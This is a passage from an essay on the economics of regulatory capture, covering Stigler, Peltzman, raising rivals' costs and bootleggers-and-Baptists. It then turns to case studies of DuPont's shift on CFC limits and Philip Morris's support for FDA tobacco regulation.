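Stigler's own tests were modest. In one, he looked at the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted low limits and farmers wanted high ones. Trucks threatened railroads most on short trips. As he expected, states allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks, where the average rail trip was longer and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also studied when states began to license barbers, lawyers and other occupations, but fewer than half of his estimates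 in that test were statistically significant.

An article in ProMarket points out that Congress dismantled much of the regulation of entry and prices within about a decade of his paper, which counted against his theory. A theory that industries buy protection needs to explain why truckers lost it in 1980 when they were still willing to pay for it.

### Peltzman's correction

Sam Peltzman thought Stigler had overstated how far regulators serve a single group. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), he assumed that a regulator wants as large a majority as possible. In his model, producers give support when profits rise, and consumers withdraw it when prices rise.

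If the monopolist in the earlier example sells 2 million units a year at $6, it makes a profit of $8 million. At a regulated price of $5.50, it sells 2.25 million units and earns $7.875 million. The firm loses $125,000, while its customers save more than $1 million. A regulator who cares even slightly about consumers' votes will order the cut. Each further cut costs the firm more than the last, so the regulator stops somewhere between the monopoly price and the competitive one.

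Peltzman's condition for the price at which the regulator stops is

M_π × f_p = −M_p

Here M_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, f_p is the extra profit from a small price rise, and −M_p is the consumer support lost from that rise. At the monopoly price, a small rise adds nothing to profit, so the left side is zero. The right side is zero only if consumers do not react.

The model also implies that regulators will favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in booms. Congress's decisions to regulate trucks in 1935 and airlines in 1938 fit this, though two laws from one decade are weak evidence. Peltzman also expected politicians to gain most from regulating industries that were either very competitive or close to monopoly, because prices in those industries were furthest from the compromise that would win the most votes.

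### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler and Peltzman wrote mainly about conflict between industries and their customers. Critics of large firms are usually concerned with conflict within an industry, where some firms use a rule against others. Oster studied this conflict in *The Strategic Use of Regulatory Investment by Industry Sub-Groups* (1982). Salop and Scheffman then set out a formal model with one dominant firm and many small competitors in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983).

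*Raising rivals' costs* means gaining from a change that costs competitors more than it costs oneself. Salop and Scheffman compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals go bankrupt. The large firm may never recover those losses. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if the rivals survive, because they sell less or charge more.

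The dominant firm may have to bear some of the new cost itself. It still gains if

price rise × units sold > its own added cost

Suppose a new safety rule costs every firm in a market $2 million a year. An incumbent sells 10 million units a year, and an entrant sells 200,000. The table compares this rule with a levy of 20 cents a unit and with a version of the rule that exempts firms selling fewer than 1 million units.

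| Rule | Cost per unit, incumbent | Cost per unit, entrant |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million a year for every firm | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| Levy of 20 cents a unit | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| $2 million a year, small firms exempt | $0.20 | $0 |

Before the rule, the entrant earned $4 a unit, or $800,000 a year. The first version of the rule turns that into a loss of $1.2 million, so the entrant leaves. If the price then rises by 50 cents, the incumbent takes in another $5 million and pays $2 million to comply, for a net gain of $3 million.

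If the price rises by less than 20 cents, the incumbent loses money, not counting what it earns from the entrant's former customers. The entrant supplied only 2% of the market, so its exit alone might not raise the price by 50 cents. The incumbent may care more about other start-ups that the rule discourages, or about how large this one would have become. The entrant might stay if its investors expect it to grow. At $4 a unit, it covers the cost of the rule once it sells 500,000 units a year.

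The levy costs the incumbent the same $2 million but hurts the entrant much less, since the entrant still earns $3.80 a unit even if the price stays the same. In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) show that the price in a competitive market cannot rise by more than the increase in the cost of supplying an extra unit. Here that increase is 20 cents, so the incumbent can at best recover the levy on the units it sells. In a later model, from Macedoni and Weinberger's *Lobbying for Regulations* (2024), large firms likewise lobby for rules that raise fixed costs, and no firm lobbies for rules that raise only the cost of each unit.

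A higher variable cost can still exclude rivals if they need more of the input that becomes more expensive. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's 1968 analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement in coal mining. If the agreement raises wages by $1 an hour, a mechanised mine that needs 12 minutes of labour per ton pays 20 cents more a ton, and a small mine that needs half an hour pays 50 cents more. If the price of coal then rises by 30 cents a ton, the mechanised mine gains and the small one loses. Hviid and Olczak write in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the early theory concentrated on variable costs like these, although critics of regulation more often complain about fixed ones.

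A size threshold reverses the first result. With small firms exempt, the incumbent pays $2 million and the entrant pays nothing. The entrant stays in the market, and the incumbent will lose customers to the entrant if it raises its price. But the threshold may also discourage the entrant from growing. Just below 1 million units, the entrant earns almost $4 million a year. Above that, it has to pay the $2 million, so it must sell more than 1.5 million units to be better off.

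### Standards, exemptions, delay and inspections

A rule can also favour incumbents without costing them much. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the dominant firm, because its products already comply. The economist Bruce Yandle found an early example in Magna Carta, which required cloth throughout England to match the width that London weavers used.

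Legislators often exempt existing products or plants from new rules, since it seems unfair to make owners rebuild what was legal when they built it. Sometimes the exemption mainly benefits another industry. Under the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977, new power plants had to clean their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Rasmusen and Zupan cite research showing that this helped high-sulphur coal mines in the Midwest and East by limiting competition from cleaner coal mined in the West.

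Delay works in a similar way. A start-up that waits a year for permission to sell, at $300,000 a month, spends $3.6 million before its first sale, while an incumbent with an approved product keeps selling. Delay can hurt incumbents too. Stigler cites an estimate that federal reviews raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6%.

Inspectors may also treat firms differently under the same rule. Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, found that in the mid-1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, inspected industries with small plants more often per worker. By 1978 that difference had almost disappeared. Small plants could instead benefit from environmental rules if officials check them less often and less carefully, according to an article on the Cato Institute's website.

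Salop and colleagues explain why a firm would rather use these methods against newcomers than against established rivals. A rival that has already built a $50 million factory will spend heavily to defeat a rule that would close it. A company that has not yet built one can invest its money elsewhere, so it has less reason to fight, and it may not exist when the legislature votes. Either competitor would hold prices down, so the firm benefits from excluding either one, but it meets less opposition when it excludes the newcomer.

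The same economists' model can rule out a profit motive when a regulation could not plausibly have benefited a firm in this way, but it cannot prove the motive in the remaining cases, because a regulation can both correct a real problem and make some producers richer. They wrote that there was little decisive evidence that firms had obtained safety or environmental laws mainly for profit.

### The cotton dust dispute

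Some of the first tests concerned cotton dust, which causes a lung disease in textile workers. In 1978 OSHA set strict limits on the dust in mills. The industry's trade association fought them, and in 1981 its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the standard was "extraordinarily severe and costly", but the Court upheld it.

Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that such a rule might make an industry more profitable even if it raised every firm's costs. Suppose complying costs eight modern mills 1 cent a yard and two old mills 5 cents. If buyers still need the old mills' cloth, the price must rise by about 5 cents to keep those mills open. The modern mills then gain about 4 cents on every yard.

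To test the idea, Maloney and McCormick examined the monthly share returns of 14 textile firms over the twelve months around 1980, when the standard took effect. They concluded that investors had expected the firms to gain, and the larger ones to gain more. They found a similar gain for copper, lead and zinc smelters after a 1973 court decision that made it harder to build new smelters in areas with clean air.

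Fourteen firms are a small sample, and many other things can move textile shares in a year. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, looked at 17 events in the history of the standard. No single event clearly moved the shares, but together the events suggested that investors expected either a loss or no effect. The study's best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23% of their market value, and it found no advantage for the larger ones. Because this study followed the rule more closely, the claim that the industry gained from it is doubtful.

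Viscusi (1984) found that the cotton dust standard had improved workers' health at a much lower cost than expected, though he thought the cost still exceeded the benefit. He also concluded that large textile firms now had a stake in keeping it. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (1985) reports that by then the trade association and the textile workers' union were sending the agency many of the same recommendations on how to amend the standard.

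The sequence is close to the one critics describe, but the large firms seem to have gained a reason to support the rule by complying with it. Once a mill has paid for new machinery, repeal would not return the money, and it would let competitors that had not yet bought any avoid the expense. A firm can therefore sincerely oppose a rule, lose, and have good commercial reasons to defend it five years later.

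### Bartel and Thomas

In a 1987 journal article, Bartel and Thomas looked for the manufacturing industries that gained from regulation and those that lost. (Thomas later did the study of small and large drug firms.) They used data on about 120 industries from 1974 to 1978, and measured the burden of regulation by OSHA's fines and each industry's spending on pollution control. They asked whether this burden affected wages and profits differently in industries with larger plants, more union members, or more of their workforce in the "Frostbelt" (the Northeast and Midwest).

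Their estimate of how regulation affected wages was

−12.39 + 0.0345 × plant size + 0.0917 × union share + 0.1526 × Frostbelt share

Plant size is the average number of workers per plant, and the shares are percentages. In an average industry, with 111 workers per plant, 44% union coverage and 43% of workers in the Frostbelt, the result is about +2, so regulation raised pay slightly. If none of the workers were in the Frostbelt, the result would be −4.5. Going from the lowest Frostbelt share to the highest changed wages by 5.4%.

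Profits followed the same pattern for unions and regions. The return on assets differed by 12.8% between no union coverage and the highest coverage. Plant size mattered much less, and any advantage from it stopped growing at about 205 workers. With union coverage and location at their averages, the estimated effect of regulation on profits was negative for small, average and very large plants.

Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionised Frostbelt firms were "clearly gaining wealth" at the expense of small, non-union firms in the South and West. Their results for profits support the claim about unions and regions better than the claim about size. They suggested that workers may have taken most of the gain, as truck drivers apparently did under the Interstate Commerce Commission, though they also distrusted their profit data. They also compared industries, whereas the theory is about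 rivals in the same market, so an industry of large plants may have coped well with regulation without taking customers from small firms.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle came to the subject as a government economist. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many already knew it, and that some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules.

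Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained the pattern using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers can help pay for campaigns. The two groups need not meet or approve of each other.

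The idea also helps to explain why rules take inefficient forms. Regulators want to avoid mistakes, disputes and angry legislators, so they favour simple, uniform rules that are easy to check. Yandle gives the example of chemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney. A limit for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction more cheaply. An incumbent that can meet the uniform rule more easily than its rivals has no reason to ask for a cheaper one.

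Yandle also offered an explanation for deregulation. He argued that new technology, population shifts or changes in fuel prices can turn a protective rule into a burden on the firms it protects, which then stop defending it. He thought rising fuel prices had done this in trucking by making roundabout routes and empty return trips more expensive, although most established truckers still defended the rules in 1980.

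Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* criticises it for leaving out voters, whose anger can move politicians without help from either group. The theory is also easy to apply too broadly, since almost any popular law makes money for somebody.

### McChesney's threats

In Stigler's theory, firms pay politicians for favours. In a 1987 article, the legal scholar Fred McChesney argued that politicians can also raise money by threatening to harm firms and then accepting payment not to. He called this rent extraction.

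Suppose a legislator introduces a bill that would cost an industry $50 million. The firms would be better off paying anything less than that to stop it. They hire lobbyists and contribute to campaigns, and the bill dies in committee. The firms have spent money just to keep the law as it was, and the legislator can introduce the bill again next year.

One of McChesney's examples was a Federal Trade Commission rule that would have made used-car dealers tell buyers about known defects. Congress had given itself the power to veto the commission's rules, and it vetoed this one in 1982 after the dealers lobbied and made political contributions. These events also fit a simpler explanation, that the dealers disliked the rule and persuaded Congress to stop it. Supporting McChesney's version would require evidence that politicians had encouraged the threat of the rule in order to collect contributions.

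### How the predictions differ

All of these accounts can explain why a company would support regulation, so the useful evidence is where their predictions differ. If a legislator proposed the $2 million safety rule, Stigler would expect established firms of all sizes to lobby together and ask for limits on new firms. Peltzman would expect the final law to include something for customers, such as a price cap. Kolko would expect support to come after the leading firms had tried and failed to control competition privately.

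Under the theory of raising rivals' costs, the 10-million-unit incumbent should support the rule and resist an exemption for small firms, while the small firms oppose the rule. The incumbent should also lose interest if the legislature replaces the rule with a levy on each unit. Yandle's theory is compatible with this split, but it adds that the incumbent will probably fail unless safety campaigners also support the rule. It also predicts that the campaigners' goal will survive in the law even if the method changes to suit the incumbent.

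McChesney would expect both large and small firms to oppose the rule and to contribute more to politicians once the bill appears. The bill should then stall, and perhaps return before the next election. A historian who studied only the laws that passed would miss such a bill.

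## DuPont and the limits on CFCs, 1974 to 1990

In the 1980s, the chemical company DuPont went from opposing limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to asking for them. CFCs, which DuPont sold as Freon, were among its best-known products. They do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make plastic foam and clean electronic parts. In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of US production capacity for CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

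In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. CFCs are stable enough to reach that height intact. Sunlight then breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. At the time, nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

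### Opposition, 1974 to 1985

A DuPont vice-president told Congress that year that the idea was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). But in 1972 DuPont had invited other producers to discuss what CFCs might do to the environment. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that 19 companies went on to fund at least $20 million of research.

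In June 1975 DuPont promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop making any CFC that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard, but the pledge left DuPont to judge which evidence was reputable. Within weeks a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman as calling the ozone-depletion theory "a load of rubbish", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace.

Customers acted before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols. Smith (1998) says that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. Most European governments did not copy the ban, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban.

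In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to limit other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, to resist the proposal. The threat of regulation soon passed because the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2 and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules.

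DuPont then stopped looking for substitutes. Smith reports that it spent $3 million to $4 million a year on them in the late 1970s and nothing in the early 1980s. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives a far higher figure for the late 1970s, about $70 million in total. Throughout these years DuPont also argued that any further limits should be international.

### From a freeze to a phase-out

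In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which no model had predicted. Sales of CFCs were also growing again, mainly for refrigeration, car air conditioners and foam. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that under almost any assumptions, continued growth in CFC use would destroy a significant amount of ozone. DuPont's internal review concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

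DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce a similar position, then issued its own statement on 26 September 1986. DuPont wrote that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but that nobody could say what rate of growth was safe, so "it now would be prudent to limit world-wide emissions". It supported a treaty to do this, and said that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if customers had a reason to buy them.

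In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20% by mid-1994, and cut it by another 30% by mid-1999. Developing countries got ten more years. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* quoted a DuPont spokeswoman as saying that cuts imposed by treaty were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment".

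On 22 February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its promise from the 1970s. The chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a team of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, but did not say when.

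### How a ban could pay

Maxwell and Briscoe, who spoke to DuPont officials, think the company's commercial interests largely explain its support for limits. By the 1980s every seller's CFCs were much the same, so buyers chose on price. The aerosol ban had left American plants with spare capacity, and prices had not outpaced inflation for more than a decade. Smith puts DuPont's after-tax profit on CFCs at 1.6% of sales in the late 1970s and 3% in the early 1980s.

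Substitutes cost more to make than CFCs, and estimates of their price at the time ranged from two to ten times that of CFCs. Heckert later wrote that they "could never hope to compete", and as long as CFCs were legal he was probably right. Once CFCs were scarce, however, most customers could afford to switch. If a $600 refrigerator contained half a kilogram of CFCs at $1.50 a kilogram, a substitute at five times the price would add $3 to its cost.

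Even a freeze would have created some demand for substitutes. If demand for CFCs grew by 4% a year while supply stayed fixed, after ten years customers would want nearly 50% more than they could buy.

A producer could gain a lot from a ban even if it sold much less. For example, a company that sold 100 million kilograms of CFCs at $1.50 a kilogram and kept 3% as profit would earn $4.5 million. If a ban halved demand and the substitute sold for $7.50 a kilogram, revenue would rise from $150 million to $375 million. Profit would then be about $11 million at a 3% margin, or nearly $38 million at 10%.

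Margins were likely to rise because few companies could make the substitutes. Each substitute required difficult chemical engineering and, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. A small firm that could run a CFC plant could not afford this. In principle, the limits therefore worked as a technology standard that raised rivals' costs. They named no company, but only firms with large laboratories could make a similar product that complied.

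A seller can also profit while an old product is running out, since scarcity pushes up its price. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, a DuPont manager explained that companies in this industry make money when a product is new and again when it is being phased out. Smith found that DuPont did not raise its CFC prices as far as it could have, because it wanted to keep its customers for the substitutes. Congress later took part of the gain from scarcity with a special tax on CFCs.

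Another popular explanation is that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents on CFCs were about to expire. They had expired in the 1940s.

### Parson's objection

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejects the idea that DuPont backed the treaty because it had a substitute ready. He told Grist (2011) that in 1979 DuPont had reported serious problems with every candidate and estimated that developing any of them would take ten years. At an EPA workshop in mid-1986 it gave the same assessment, having done no research in between. When the negotiators moved from a freeze to a 50% cut, DuPont and the other American producers "screamed bloody murder". The important advances in developing substitutes began in early 1988, and Parson thinks the threat of regulation produced them.

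He traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. His description fits an article Maxwell published that year with Sanford Weiner. In a later, more careful account, Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont had made only limited progress on substitutes by 1986, and that it was the European producers who suspected a breakthrough.

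Roger Pielke Jr., who writes on climate policy, thinks Parson's claims are "way overstated". In a reply reprinted in the blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011), he points out that DuPont had identified HFC-134a, the leading substitute for refrigeration, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. DuPont also applied for more than 20 patents on substitutes just before and after the Montreal Protocol. The head of its Freon division spoke of "a billion-pound market out there".

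That remark dates from 1988, so it is weak evidence of what DuPont wanted in 1986. Having a patented process also doesn't mean a company is ready to manufacture. In March 1988 HFC-134a still faced about five years of safety tests, and DuPont had recently learned that a promising solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* warned that DuPont could lose its lead to competitors if HFC-134a failed too.

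DuPont's research budget supports Parson's view. According to Smith, spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, stayed below half the company's usual rate until after the treaty. Falkner reports that it then rose to more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. If DuPont had backed the treaty mainly to win a new market, it would probably have spent more on substitutes sooner.

DuPont's protests against the 50% cut are harder to interpret. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. A slow transition would suit a company that hoped to sell substitutes eventually but still had usable CFC plants. The Alliance also stopped protesting sooner than Parson suggests. In December 1987 it praised the EPA's proposed rules for carrying out the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

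### Foreign competitors, science and lawsuits

Fear of rules that applied only to American companies explains the timing in 1986 better than the hope of new profits. *Ozone Depletion Revisited* notes that a 1977 law had directed the EPA to regulate unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer. By mid-1986 EPA officials were saying in public that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the head of the Alliance believed strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. Such rules would have given ICI and Atochem more of the market, as the aerosol ban had done.

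DuPont had asked since 1980 that any new limits be international, so its change of position in 1986 was about whether there should be new limits at all. The Europeans were in less of a hurry. In February 1987 the United States accused some European governments and companies of trying to delay an agreement, according to a New York Times report in a file from the Reagan Library (2024). Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont's support for the final treaty depended on assurances that no clause would favour European producers. DuPont seems to have been more concerned with not losing ground to large foreign rivals than with getting rid of small ones.

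The scientific explanation best fits DuPont's change of position in March 1988, which came nine days after the panel reported and twenty days after the company's chairman had defended the old position. A manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. They may not have needed to, since CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales and the company had been preparing for substitutes since 1986. DuPont officials also expected the report to bring faster regulation, and the head of external affairs argued that a competitor would announce first if DuPont waited.

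Science explains the 1986 decision less well. The Antarctic findings were more than a year old by then, and DuPont said in its statement that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. It gave renewed sales growth as its reason. But its own scientists' calculations came just before the decision, so the new research probably had some influence.

Fear of lawsuits is the weakest explanation. Someone with skin cancer might have sued a company that broke a public promise to stop selling a dangerous product, and that risk grew once a DuPont scientist sat on the panel. But Maxwell and Briscoe do not mention lawsuits among the company's reasons, and DuPont was still selling CFCs in 1995.

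Most likely, DuPont accepted limits in 1986 because it expected American ones anyway, and the prospect of selling substitutes made them easier to accept. The new measurements then determined when it would give up CFCs. By then it had a clear commercial interest in everyone else giving them up too.

### Who made the substitutes

After 1987 the large producers worked together on safety but competed on almost everything else. Thirteen of them, including DuPont, set up joint programmes to test substitutes for toxicity and environmental effects. DuPont's participation seems inconsistent with an attempt to keep the other big companies out. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would make HFC-134a commercially in Texas from 1990, slightly ahead of ICI. By 1993 DuPont had invested more than $500 million and was making substitutes at eight plants.

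Falkner argues that these investments shaped the treaty as well as the market. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they relied on companies to tell them what was possible. When DuPont announced its phase-out, the head of the EPA called it an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could be available soon. A company ahead in research can therefore bring about a stricter rule by showing that it can meet one.

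The companies' choice of substitute then affected what governments asked for. DuPont and Atochem invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, while ICI concentrated on HFCs. HCFCs still contain chlorine but damage ozone less than CFCs, and the 1987 treaty did not limit them. HFCs, such as HFC-134a, contain no chlorine. In the 1980s the United States had pressed for strict limits on CFCs and the Europeans had held back. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to certain HCFCs. The main exception was France, where Atochem was based.

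Maxwell and Briscoe name small producers, especially those in developing countries, as the main losers. In 1990 developing countries asked for access to the new technology. Richer countries agreed to a fund to help with the cost of switching, but they rejected compulsory licences, which would have forced companies like DuPont to share their patents. That decision protected DuPont, whether or not DuPont had asked for it. Still, nobody seems to have counted the producers that closed, and fewer than six large companies already dominated the industry.

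DuPont also faced competition it had not planned for. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or adopted methods that required no cleaning, which destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 only about 15% of the former uses of ozone-destroying chemicals had switched to other fluorinated chemicals. If the company in the earlier example had kept only 15% of its volume, its revenue at the higher price would have been about $113 million, less than it had earned from CFCs.

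### A self-interested change that helped

The treaty worked. Countries tightened it repeatedly after 1987, and by 2017 they had ended 99% of production of the chemicals it controlled. According to the 2022 international assessment, cited in the WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep their current policies.

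The ozone hole varies from year to year with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, according to the WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual winds and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. It estimates that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the atmosphere still held as much of these chemicals as in 2000.

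DuPont's motives therefore matter less to the public than critics of corporate lobbying might expect. The danger was real, and protecting the ozone layer required a worldwide treaty. An American company that wanted its foreign competitors to face the same limits had good reason to support one. The United States might have obtained a treaty without DuPont, but the company ended the industry's united opposition by changing sides.

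DuPont did not control the regulation that followed. It had hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, and in 1990 it told Congress that they were necessary for the transition away from CFCs and that even the threat of regulation would discourage investment in them. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, and included an eventual ban on the one that companies sold most.

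## Philip Morris and FDA control of tobacco, 1996 to 2026

In the 1990s Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, went to court to stop the FDA from regulating cigarettes. From 2000 it lobbied for a law that would let the FDA regulate them, while its main competitors complained that such a law would protect Marlboro.

In August 1996, the FDA issued a rule limiting cigarette advertising and sales to minors. The agency reasoned that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it, so its existing powers over medicines covered both. The large manufacturers sued together. According to *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009), they argued that the FDA had no authority because they did not sell cigarettes as a treatment for anything. They lost in the district court but won on appeal, and on 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four.

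The Court's reasoning helps explain why the companies had fought so hard. The FDA may allow a drug or device only if it is safe for its intended use, and no cigarette could pass that test. The majority concluded that the FDA would have had to ban cigarettes, and that Congress had never intended a ban.

Philip Morris had changed its position a few weeks before the ruling. According to an industry memo of 23 February 2000, which Barker cites, the industry had opposed the FDA because the agency treated tobacco like a "medical product". The memo supported "sensible regulation", which would respect adults' right to smoke and guide companies towards "less risky" products. Within a week a Philip Morris executive told the New York Times that the company was open to some regulation.

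At that point Philip Morris had won in the appeals court and had a good chance of winning again. Its competitors were puzzled, and in 2002 a lobbyist for one of them told Slate, "I find their positions to be nuts." The remark suggests that at least one competitor did not see Philip Morris's position as a plan to shut out rivals.

The change was less sudden inside the company. *Tobacco Company Efforts*, a study of papers released through lawsuits, describes a 1999 presentation at Philip Morris on the prospects for regulation worldwide, given while the company was still fighting the FDA in court. The presentation suggested that it would be "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions, such as how to measure a reduction in harm.

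### What the company's papers show

Philip Morris is unusually well documented because a legal settlement required it and three other tobacco companies to release internal papers. American states had sued the industry over the cost of treating smokers, and 46 of them settled with the four companies in 1998. The industry agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*.

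McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched an online library of these papers, starting with terms such as "FDA" and "regulatory strategy". They concluded that support for regulation was part of a wider effort to repair the company's poor image, which was hurting its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. Philip Morris also hoped that regulation would make it look like a legitimate business and improve its position in lawsuits. It wanted the public to see smoking as a risky choice made by informed adults, whereas health campaigners saw a public health problem.

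Philip Morris used opinion polls to win support for its position. UCSF (2005), where McDaniel and Malone worked, reports that some polls contrasted two extremes, which made it appear that the public agreed with the company. Republicans in Congress were reluctant to expand government regulation, so the company's lobbyists showed them polls in which suburban swing voters, on whom the Republican majority depended, favoured FDA control of tobacco. Philip Morris also criticised two early bills in public while privately gathering votes for them, because it did not want to appear to dictate terms to Congress.

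The papers contain strong evidence that protection from lawsuits was one of Philip Morris's commercial aims, at least at first. When a draft bill in 2000 left out a clause that would have pre-empted some claims for damages under state law, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, reported telling congressional staff that "we would do everything in our power to kill this bill". Philip Morris nevertheless supported the law that Congress eventually passed, which left smokers free to sue.

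McDaniel and Malone's summary of their results doesn't mention competitors. This is some evidence that Philip Morris wasn't trying to keep out rivals, but they had set out to study the company's image, and a search on market share might have found different documents. Philip Morris's staff also knew by 2000 that courts could publish what they wrote, so they had reason not to put such a motive in writing. In public the company did complain about unfair competition, but from smugglers and counterfeiters. Its statement in Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures* lists the "unlevel playing field" created by illegal cigarettes among the problems that a law should address.

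### The 2009 Act and its effect on competition

President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 22 June 2009. Philip Morris sold 50.4% of American cigarettes in the last quarter of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*, and R.J. Reynolds, the next largest company, had about 28%. Reynolds and Lorillard argued that the law would make it harder to sell smaller brands or launch new products. CBS News reports that Lorillard called the law "the Marlboro Monopoly Act".

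The advertising limits are the clearest example of how the Act could favour Philip Morris over its rivals. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* lists bans on sponsoring sport and entertainment, on outdoor advertisements within 1,000 feet of a school or playground, and on colour or pictures in most other advertisements. Smokers already knew Marlboro, so it could do without advertising more easily than a little-known brand could. Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued to overturn the limits in August 2009, and Philip Morris did not join them. But the 1998 settlement had already ended billboard advertising, and the courts later struck down the ban on colour and pictures, so the Act changed less than either side had expected.

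Another clause lets companies keep selling any tobacco product that was on the American market on 15 February 2007 without asking the FDA. The bill's sponsors introduced an earlier version of it that day, so the date may have been meant to stop companies from rushing out products before the law passed. Still, Philip Morris probably knew about the date in advance. SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation* reports that lobbyists for its parent company, Altria, were handing out summaries of the bill before it was introduced.

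The exemption applied equally to Marlboro and to Reynolds's and Lorillard's brands. It therefore protected all the incumbents from newcomers, as George Stigler would have predicted, but gave Philip Morris no special advantage over the others. Still, Philip Morris, as the market leader, had the most to gain if market shares stayed as they were.

Anything newer needs the FDA's permission. There are three routes:

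- a full application, which must show that selling the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health";
- a report showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one on sale in February 2007;
- an exemption for a small change to an additive.

The second route is easier for a company with old products, because it already has the data for the comparison. But even an incumbent must apply if it changes an old product. Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by Altria subsidiaries, gives the example of a new antimicrobial agent in the paper around a filter. In 2011 companies submitted about 3,600 equivalence reports, and the FDA could not review them within 180 days. Such delays hurt a company that wants to change its products more than one that is satisfied with selling an existing product such as Marlboro.

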